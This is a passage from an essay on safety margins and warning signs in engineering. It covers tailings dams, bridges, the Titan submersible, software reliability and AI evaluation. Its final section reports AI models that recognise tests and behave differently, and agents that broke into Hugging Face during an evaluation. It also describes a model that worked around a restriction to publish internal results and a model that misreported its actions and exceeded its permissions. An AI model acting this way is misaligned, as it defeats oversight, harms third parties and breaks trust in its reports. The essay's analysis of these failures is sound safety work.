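The mining industry, investors and the United Nations responded to Brumadinho with the 2020 *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*. Under its Requirement 4.6, quoted by Herza and Singh, operators must "identify and address brittle failure modes with conservative design criteria", so the protection comes from the design rather than from monitoring. During the consultation on the draft, Bjelkevik (2020) had asked for a clarification that the observational method does not guarantee against sudden failure by liquefaction, since it works only if engineers have already identified every relevant failure mode and know what to measure for each.

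It doesn't give a number, and it doesn't define brittle failure either, as Herza, Smith and Singh point out. The usual measure for soils is Bishop's brittleness index, the share of peak strength that the soil loses. For the undrained tailings in the table it is (78 − 19)/78, or about 0.75, and Herza and Singh advise particular attention when it is above 0.4. But the index is the same whether a soil loses its strength over a tiny movement or gradually over a large one, and only the gradual loss gives people time to act. Herza and Singh therefore propose a second measure, the steepest loss of strength per millimetre of movement.

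Canadian and Australian dam guidelines commonly call for a factor of safety of about 1.5 in long-term conditions, and between 1.0 and 1.2 when the calculation uses the strength left after an earthquake or liquefaction. The designer's choice of strength can matter more than the factor. The location in the table easily meets 1.5 on drained strength but fails to meet it on undrained strength. To reach even 1.1 with the strength left after collapse, the shear stress would have to fall from 70 kPa to about 18 kPa, which would require a much flatter slope or a huge supporting bank. Herza and Singh add that the recommended factors don't allow for engineers misunderstanding how the soil fails, and raising the factor from 1.3 to 1.5 would not cover the gap between the table's first and third rows.

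Crous argues that treating everything below the water level as undrained is "over-conservative", and recommends using drained strength with suitable allowances for water pressure. Crous tested small model slopes in a centrifuge, which spins them fast enough for the stresses inside to match those in a full-size slope. The tests raised the water level, removed support from the toe, added loads at the top and bottom, and injected fluid to imitate drilling. Loose slopes failed rapidly, but typically only when the drained factor of safety was close to 1. Even then, water pressure in the sand fell more often than it rose, and the rises were confined to small areas.

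Crous tested fine silica sand, so this may not hold for other tailings. If it did, a spot with a drained factor of 3.2 would be quite safe, and owners could save a great deal of earthmoving. The Brumadinho tailings, however, contained less than 10 per cent quartz, were mostly iron and had bonds between the grains. In the 2025 modelling paper, the dam was only marginally stable on undrained strength, and modest changes were enough to bring it down. The Pretoria results are a good reason to test a mine's own tailings before paying for the worst case, but they don't justify assuming drained strength for bonded tailings that nobody has tested.

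Others object to using a single factor of safety at all. The expert panel generated forty computer versions of Dam I from the same site data, varying the arrangement of weak and strong material, and their factors of safety ranged from 0.5 to 2.2, according to the modelling paper. SRK Consulting's *Probabilistic Tailings Dam Safety* reports a 2025 talk in which the firm's consultant Alejo Sfriso called for using a probability of failure instead of a single factor. His team's computer model subjects a dam to a load on the crest, a movement at the toe and a rise in the water level, alone and in combination. The results form a boundary between combinations that the dam survives and those that make it fail. The computer then draws 100,000 random combinations and counts how many cross the boundary.

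Modern codes for concrete, steel and bridges still use factors, so Sfriso exaggerated when he said that the factor of safety no longer exists in those fields. His method also still requires guesswork. In his example, the answer depends almost entirely on how well someone can predict the water level. A rise of two metres cuts the crest load that would cause failure from 120 kPa to 20 kPa. If the actual load averages 60 kPa with a standard deviation of 20 kPa, the chance of failure is about 1 in 740 at the normal water level and 98 per cent after the rise. The total chance of failure is then about 1 per cent if such a rise has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, and about 5 per cent if it has a 5 per cent chance.

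By the same calculation, instruments may be better used to measure water level than movement. Brittle tailings may hardly move before they fail, but their water level can rise days or weeks beforehand. An operator who knows that a two-metre rise would use up most of the margin can start pumping after half a metre. The operator is then monitoring the margin itself instead of waiting for a precursor. This still requires a sound model of the dam because, as Peck warned, the link between measured water pressure and the factor of safety is seldom simple. It also can't detect a trigger that leaves the water level unchanged, such as creep.

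### A bridge that should crack before it falls

Canada's bridge code lowers its targets for elements that give warning. German engineers assess some older concrete bridges by calculating whether they would give warning before failing. These bridges contain prestressing tendons, steel wires under tension that squeeze the concrete together. Tendons made of certain older types of steel can corrode and snap inside the concrete, where inspectors can't see them. The engineers assume that tendons break one after another until ordinary traffic opens a visible crack, and check whether the remaining steel could still carry the full load. If it could, regular inspection should find the crack in time.

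Suppose the tendons squeeze the underside of a bridge with a stress of 10 megapascals (MPa), everyday loads pull on it with 8 MPa, and the concrete can resist 2 MPa of tension. A crack opens when the tendons supply less than 6 MPa, which happens once 40 per cent of them have broken. If the intact bridge could carry twice its everyday load, it can now carry about 1.2 times its everyday load, so the crack appears before the bridge collapses. If the concrete can resist 4 MPa instead, the crack appears only after 60 per cent of the tendons have broken. With that many broken, the bridge could carry only 0.8 times its everyday load, so it would collapse before cracking. As with the fused glass beads, the stronger material gives poorer warning, so an assessor who underestimates the concrete's strength will be too optimistic about the warning.

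About 100 metres of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe at around three in the morning on 11 September 2024. The last tram had crossed that section minutes before, and nobody was hurt. Investigators led by Steffen Marx of the Dresden University of Technology attributed the collapse mainly to corrosion cracking of the tendons, which had begun when moisture reached the steel during construction around 1970. Most of the tendons in the deck at the point of failure were already damaged, but regular inspections had not revealed how many had broken.

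Engineers then fitted acoustic sensors to the two remaining decks to detect snapping wires. When the sensors recorded new breaks in spring 2025, the authorities stopped shipping beneath the bridge, and the city demolished both decks. Monitoring could protect people here because a deck contains many wires that break one at a time, and closing a bridge takes minutes. But the sensors could not count the wires that had broken before installation.

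### The noises in Titan's hull

OceanGate made acoustic monitoring a main part of its case for carrying people to the wreck of the Titanic. No independent body had certified its submersible, Titan, whose hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a deep-diving vessel. Sensors picked up the sound of breaking fibres and gauges measured how far the hull deformed, so that the pilot could turn back if the hull began to fail. In 2018 David Lochridge, then the company's director of marine operations, warned that such a system might give only milliseconds of notice. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded during a descent, killing all five people on board.

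The sensors had given warning much earlier than that. On 15 July 2022, as Titan surfaced from its eightieth dive, people on board heard a loud bang, which the sensors also recorded. OceanGate attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. On later dives, the gauges showed that the hull was deforming differently than before.

In August 2025 the US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation called the disaster preventable and blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. It found that OceanGate had relied too heavily on the monitoring system and then failed to act on its data. In October the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the layers of the hull had probably begun to separate by the end of the eightieth dive. OceanGate's analysis of the monitoring data was flawed, so the company did not realise that Titan should have left service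 at once.

Unlike the detectors on the Super Puma helicopter, Titan's sensors recorded the damage, and OceanGate had eleven months after the bang in which to withdraw the vessel. But the company had never established the hull's real strength and durability, so it had no sound basis for deciding which reading meant it must stop. Setting that limit would have required breaking test hulls and comparing their last readings, the same kind of evidence a designer needs to set a margin.

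## What a margin can mean for software

A hull that survives a dive to 4,000 metres will also survive a dive to 3,900, unless something damages it between the dives. One test therefore covers a range of depths. This doesn't work for software, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail completely on an input that is almost the same.

Software also has no equivalent of fatigue or corrosion. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program's faults are present from the beginning. The program fails when an input reaches one of them, and the failures look random only because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If one input in a billion triggers a fault and the program handles 10 inputs a second, it will fail about once every three years. Installing a fresh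 copy does not help, because it has the same fault.

### No tolerance between tests

Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) argue in *Evaluation of safety-critical software* that software lacks the continuity on which physical margins rely. If a beam is sound under 5 tonnes and under 10, an engineer can assume that it will hold 7, because a small change in load makes only a small change in the beam's behaviour. Continuity also justifies manufacturing tolerances, since a shaft a hundredth of a millimetre too thick works almost as well as a perfect one. It also lets the engineer predict roughly how much strength another centimetre of steel will add.

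Neighbouring inputs can take different paths through a program, so a payroll program may pass tests for 28 February and 1 March but crash on 29 February. The code also has no useful tolerance for error, since one wrong character may do nothing or stop the whole program, and adding 30 per cent more code does not make a program 30 per cent stronger.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years.

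In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a US government panel on computing for missile defence and submitted eight short essays on why he believed the missile defence software could not be trusted.

The argument is strongest for programs that make many separate decisions. A program that only averages temperature readings behaves continuously over nearly its whole range, and testers who can read the code may know where the breaks in its behavior are. Physical systems can also change abruptly, as the tailings at Brumadinho did. But a beam has only a few such breaks, which engineers can usually locate, while a large program has thousands, including some that its programmers never intended.

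### Margins that software does have

Programs run on machines with finite resources, so engineers can measure how close a program comes to using them up. The figures in this table are made up.

| Quantity | Expected peak | Limit | Factor of safety | What may happen beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes | 1.3 | The operating system stops the program |
| Processing time per cycle | 8 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1.25 | A command arrives too late |
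| Size of a number | 10,000 | 32,767 | 3.3 | The number doesn't fit into its storage space |
| Load | 700 requests a second | 1,000 requests a second | 1.4 | A queue builds up |

Some of these quantities can also be used to predict a failure. If a program fails to release memory it has finished with, and its memory use grows by 50 megabytes a day, one gigabyte of spare memory lasts about 20 days. An operator who watches the trend can restart the program before the memory runs out.

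Such margins can require few extra resources. A 16-bit number that can be positive or negative goes up to 32,767, while a 32-bit one goes up to about 2.1 billion. Doubling the storage therefore multiplies the limit by about 65,536, far more than doubling the steel in a beam would multiply its strength. But these margins protect only against running out of a resource. More memory would not stop the payroll program from crashing on 29 February.

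### Ariane 5 and the margin from another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a number that did not fit into its storage space.

Two inertial reference units measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. A value above 32,767 caused an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

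The project partners knew that conversions could fail in this way, and their analysis found seven variables at risk. Because they also aimed to use at most 80 per cent of the computer's processing capacity, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". In effect, they kept spare processing capacity by relying on a margin between the values they expected and the largest that could be converted.

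The software came from Ariane 4, where the second margin existed. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Suppose the variable peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, a factor of safety of about 3.3. If it rose in proportion to velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5 and the factor would drop to 0.66. Under that assumption, any factor below 5 on Ariane 4 would have been too small for Ariane 5. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

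The flight looked normal until about 36 seconds into the sequence, when the backup unit shut down. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later because both ran the same software on nearly the same data. This was a common-cause failure, and a third identical unit would have shut down too. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as if it were flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

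The calculation that caused the error served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown, which had happened once, in 1989. Engineers kept it on Ariane 5 so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets.

According to Lions, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The inquiry also objected to the automatic shutdown, which reflected a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to a backup works when a chip burns out, but not when both units share the same fault. The inquiry recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates. If the units had followed that rule, exceeding the limit would have corrupted only a number the rocket didn't need, and the rocket would not have been destroyed.

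### Cloudflare's limit of 200

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, it stopped delivering much of that traffic. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), published the same day, describes how a file exceeded a limit set well above normal use.

Part of the company's software estimates whether a visitor is a person or an automated program. It reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses to make the estimate. The software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features and was using about 60, so the factor of safety was about 3.3.

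At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries, because the people who wrote it had assumed that it would have access to only one set of tables. The new file had more than 200 features. The software had no way to handle this error and stopped. If these figures are right, the number of features must have more than tripled from 60, although Prince writes that the file doubled in size.

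The margin was large enough for gradual growth. If Cloudflare had added 10 features a year, someone would have had 14 years to notice that the file was approaching the limit of 200. An alarm at 150 features would have helped in that case, but not on 18 November, when the file went from about 60 features to more than 200 in one step. Scatter in the strength of steel rarely produces a threefold error, so a factor of 3 covers nearly all of it. A faulty query, however, can multiply a number by two, ten or a thousand, and nobody can predict which from past file sizes.

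The symptoms were also misleading. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so at first it alternated between good and bad files. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, so the staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they restored an older file.

As with Ariane, the damage depended on how the software responded to the limit. If the program had rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one, visitors would probably have noticed nothing. But a fallback also has to be safe. An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real people.

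Operators can also create a warning by releasing changes in stages. Suppose a company sends a new file to 1 per cent of its machines and waits ten minutes before sending it to the rest. If the file is bad, those first machines still fail without warning, but the company can then withhold it from the other 99 per cent. The drawback is delay. Cloudflare distributed this file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

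Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a plan to make failures smaller, which the company drew up after two outages, one in November and one on 5 December. The second affected 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the November outage, including safer handling of configuration changes.

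### Overload that outlasts its cause

After the old file was restored on 18 November, customers who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried again. The backlog and repeated attempts overwhelmed the panel from 14:40 to 15:30, until engineers added capacity.

In some systems, an overload can continue indefinitely after its cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, and say that nothing in the past points to it. Tanglao (2022), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, quotes their finding that it can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or bugs. The root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

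Retries are a good example. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Users' software waits five seconds for an answer, then sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. Now the service stops for ten seconds:

1. During the stop, 7,000 new requests arrive. Half of them have waited five seconds before the stop ends, which adds 3,500 repeats.
2. When the service restarts, it has 10,500 requests waiting, or more than ten seconds of work. It answers them in order.
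3. Every new request therefore waits longer than five seconds, and the user's software gives up and sends it again. The service still spends time on the abandoned request.
4. With three attempts for each request, 2,100 now arrive every second. The service can handle only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing although the original problem is over.

The service is fully working, but almost every answer comes too late. It can recover only if new requests fall below 333 a second, since 3 × 333 is about 1,000. Below that load, the service recovers from any interruption by itself. From 333 to 1,000 requests a second, it works well until something interrupts it for long enough. Above 1,000, it is overloaded from the start.

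The spare capacity of 300 requests a second prevents some failures. After a stop of two seconds, 1,400 requests are waiting, but none has waited more than about two seconds, so no client software times out and the service clears the queue in about five seconds. Spare capacity also covers a rise in demand of up to 43 per cent. To guarantee recovery after a long stop, however, the service would need a capacity of more than 2,100 requests a second, a factor of safety of 3 instead of 1.4, and two-thirds of that capacity would normally be idle.

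Charapko makes the same point about cost in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, and advises operators to accept that they are running in the vulnerable range and manage the risk. In this example they could limit retries to 10 per cent of new requests, which would cost much less than tripling the hardware. The load would then never exceed 770 requests a second, and the service would recover with its existing capacity.

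In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They found them at organisations of very different sizes and studied 22 of the failures in depth. Brooker (2021) praised the original paper on metastable failures but thought it exaggerated its novelty, because similar problems were familiar in control systems, health care and operations research.

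An operator may see no warning in the response times, which look normal at 700 requests a second. But the vulnerable range can be calculated in advance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory, simulation and trial versions of a service to predict when it is vulnerable. The operator can then monitor how far the service is from that range, as a tailings dam operator watches the water level instead of waiting for the dam to move.

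### Three billion hours without a failure

Margins on memory or load do not cover mistakes in a program's logic. Engineers can instead measure how often the program fails, but this takes too long for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli cite typical requirements of a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours.

By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers running at once would need 34 years. An airline fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. If the program fails and someone corrects it, the count should strictly start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

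Butler and Finelli considered whether the improvement after each correction could shorten the test. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

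Testing is much more practical for software that acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day, and testers can run each test and check the answer in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time for the same requirement falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A reactor's shutdown software, for example, may have to act only once a year. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or three weeks at one test a minute, if the tests resemble real emergencies.

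Also in 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that Bayesian statistics does not remove the problem. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s) by a standard calculation. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, the assessor needs a billion hours without a failure. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

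IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts statistical evidence from a program's operating history. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, instead relies on how developers specify, write and check a program, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm.

### Limits on what designers may claim

Some industries cap the reliability that designers may claim for software, however good its test record. In the nuclear industry, assessors commonly treat about one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that a designer can claim for a single software-based system. If a designer estimates one failure in a million demands, the cap leaves room for that estimate to be wrong by a factor of 100.

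The cap resembles a factor of safety, but it applies to the reliability claimed for the software and doesn't improve the program. The added safety comes from the other protection the cap requires. If a plant needs its shutdown to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the software is credited with 1 failure in 10,000, the plant also needs a backup that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the two must fail independently.

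A conservative Bayesian estimate gives some credit for careful development as well as for tests. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program has no faults, but has no idea how often it would fail if it does have one. After T hours without a failure, the estimated failure rate is

(0.1 × λe^(−λT)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λT))

where λ is the failure rate of a faulty program. Because λ is unknown, the assessor chooses the value that makes the estimate highest. A very high λ would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very low one adds little risk. The worst value is about 1/T, which gives an estimate of about 0.04/T.

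For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T must be about 39 million hours, instead of the billion required with no prior opinion. Running the test for that long on one computer would still take about 4,500 years. The 39 million figure also depends on the 90 per cent, which no test of this program can confirm.

A simple backup makes better use of such confidence. Suppose tests show that a complex main program fails once in 10,000 demands. The backup does one simple thing, such as shutting down a reactor when its temperature passes a limit, and an assessor puts the chance that it has any fault at 1 in 100. If the backup has no fault, the two programs cannot both fail. If it has one, the assessor can assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main program does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million.

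This calculation assumes that the assessor's doubts about the main program and the backup are separate, but not that a faulty backup fails independently of the main program. If the main program and the backup rely on the same wrong temperature limit, the result is too optimistic. Simplicity matters because people can check a few lines of logic completely, whereas 99 per cent confidence in a million lines would be hard to justify. On Ariane 5, the backup unit was identical to the main one, so it was no easier to check.

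### Programs that fail together

Another method is to have separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and to use the majority answer. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two versions give a wrong answer on the same run. If the versions fail independently, this happens about 3 times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run a second. If they don't, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

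John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from one specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on 700 of them.

With that average, if the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Researchers argued over the credibility of such experiments, but according to Butler and Finelli, other experiments confirmed the result.

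Teams that never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and 7 per cent of programmers get any given hard input wrong, while nobody gets an easy one wrong. A version then fails on 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.07 per cent, of inputs, the same average as in the experiment. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07², or 49 in a million. That is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.0007², or about 0.5 in a million.

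Voting between three such versions would still lower the failure rate from 700 in a million to about 140, a fivefold improvement. But an engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would expect an improvement of nearly 500 times.

The engineer could measure joint failures directly, but for very reliable programs this takes as long as testing a single one. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, the system would fail about 3 times in 10 billion hours, but suppose joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

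## Whether AI failures come without warning, and what testing can establish

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and someone who reads the code can sometimes find the input that will break it. AI developers instead train a model on large amounts of data, and nobody can tell how it will behave by inspecting the result. Developers use model evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do. They can be surprised when a new model has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked, or when a model that passed every test does harm in use.

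### A jump on one test and a steady rise on many

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a new OpenAI model scored 62.7 per cent, and described a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do.

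The March score alone gave little reason to expect this. But progress near zero is easier to see in odds (successes divided by failures) than in percentages. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March. In late July another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.16 per cent, or odds of about 1 to 2.3. In early September the odds were about 1.7 to 1. The odds grew 86-fold in the first four months and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled every month throughout, with no jump. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and in March there was only one score to extrapolate from.

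Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is close to that trend.

An index of general ability can rise steadily while scores on one test jump, because steady growth can carry models past that test's difficulty within months. ARC Prize adds that progress on a single game is close to all or nothing. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. For safety, the single test often matters more, since harm usually depends on a specific ability, such as breaking into computers. Researchers can use the index to anticipate that new abilities are coming, but not to predict which ones.

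Scores also depend on how testers run the model. The 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, with reasoning effort at its maximum. At low effort on the same harness, Astra scored only 17.5 per cent. With a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of effort. An evaluator who had tried only low effort on the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the model. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers therefore have to look for the setup in which it performs best, and someone else may find a better one after the release.

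### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that these sudden jumps in ability might be a mirage caused by the choice of measure.

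Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds only if it gets all of them right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a multi-step task, a model whose success rate per step rises from 50 to 70 per cent still fails almost every time, but a further rise of similar size gives it a one in three chance of success. If all jumps were of this kind, developers could use the success rate per step as a precursor.

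Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size, and again at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. The change was still sharp in validation loss, a smooth measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The survey also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two distinct groups, even on smoother measures. Developers who repeat a training recipe could therefore get a model with an ability that the previous one lacked.

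Du and colleagues proposed a different definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025): an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition is more useful as a warning because developers can watch the loss fall during training, but they need earlier models to learn at what loss the ability appears. According to the survey, Krakauer and colleagues think a curve can't show whether an ability is emergent without an account of the mechanism inside the model.

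The dispute matters less for safety than for science. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, only the complete attack does harm. A smooth measure of the individual steps gives warning only if someone tracks it and knows which level is dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

A steel rod breaks at the same load in a laboratory and in a bridge, but an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

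Suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in 1 real task out of 100, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will see the behaviour in only 1 test out of 1,000. If it recognises every test, they will never see it, and running more tests of the same kind won't help, just as repeating the inspection of the Chicago turbine disk would not have helped.

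Improvements are also hard to interpret if a model can recognise tests. If developers retrain the model and the failures they see drop from 10 in 1,000 tests to 1, the model may be behaving better or may just have become better at spotting tests. Evaluators can make tests more like real work or check the model's behaviour in real work directly, but checking real work finds a failure only after it has happened.

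### Signs before the July attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July.

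OpenAI had warning signs well before that. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

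The first known sign therefore came about six weeks before the main attack, and the alert came 11 days before it. Stopping an evaluation should take much less than 11 days. As with the bang in Titan's hull, the people responsible had a usable warning sign but did not recognise its significance. How poor their judgement was depends partly on how many similar alerts had been false alarms, since a company that stopped work at every alert might get little done.

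Monitoring was too slow to prevent harm once the attack had begun. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The tendency behind the attack also seems to have grown gradually. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for tasks they completed this way, which may have reinforced the behaviour. Developers could have seen the increase by counting these episodes. At Brumadinho, too, there were signs for years that the dam was weak, whether or not its instruments could have given warning in the last days.

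OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes earlier, smaller breaches by a model designed to work by itself for long periods. Previous models gave up and returned to the user when restrictions blocked them, but the new model often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction, then published results it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI's tests before internal use had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and added monitoring before restoring access.

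The restriction had a weakness that earlier models never found because they gave up too soon. This acted as a safety margin that nobody had designed or measured. The Ariane 5 rocket lost a margin in much the same way when it reused software that had been safe only because Ariane 4 built up speed more slowly.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it found the evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Both can be true, because the account covered limited internal use of one model and the attack came out of an evaluation. But the clean record in internal use did not predict what happened in the evaluation.

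OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Other companies have therefore had more warning than OpenAI did. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state attorney general alleges the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that is true, and many of the 80 came first, the attack came with even more warning. OpenAI also described new safeguards that month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, because the incident showed that isolating the models was not enough.

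### A release that testing stopped

Internal tests revealed problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in time for OpenAI to shelve its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

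NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in one respect, giving up less often when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. The July account suggests one reason to worry about this improvement, since a model that doesn't give up will test its restrictions for longer.

The decision resembles a proof test in which a weak tank bursts on the test bench instead of in a rocket. But passing a proof test shows that a tank can hold every lower pressure, at least on that day, while passing an evaluation shows only that a model behaved well on those tasks, under those conditions. Failing an evaluation is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has a bad tendency than passing is evidence that it has none.

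### What 3,000 clean trials allow

Suppose, more favourably, that a model can't recognise tests and that the test tasks are exactly like real ones. Evaluators run 3,000 trials and see no failures. By the rule of three, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a billion times, a rate just below that limit would mean almost a million failures.

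The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is:

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 trials without a failure | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1 |

A billion uses is a realistic figure. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), widely used models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. Many of the failures would be harmless, such as a clumsy answer, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, 3,000 clean trials provide little reassurance.

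### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

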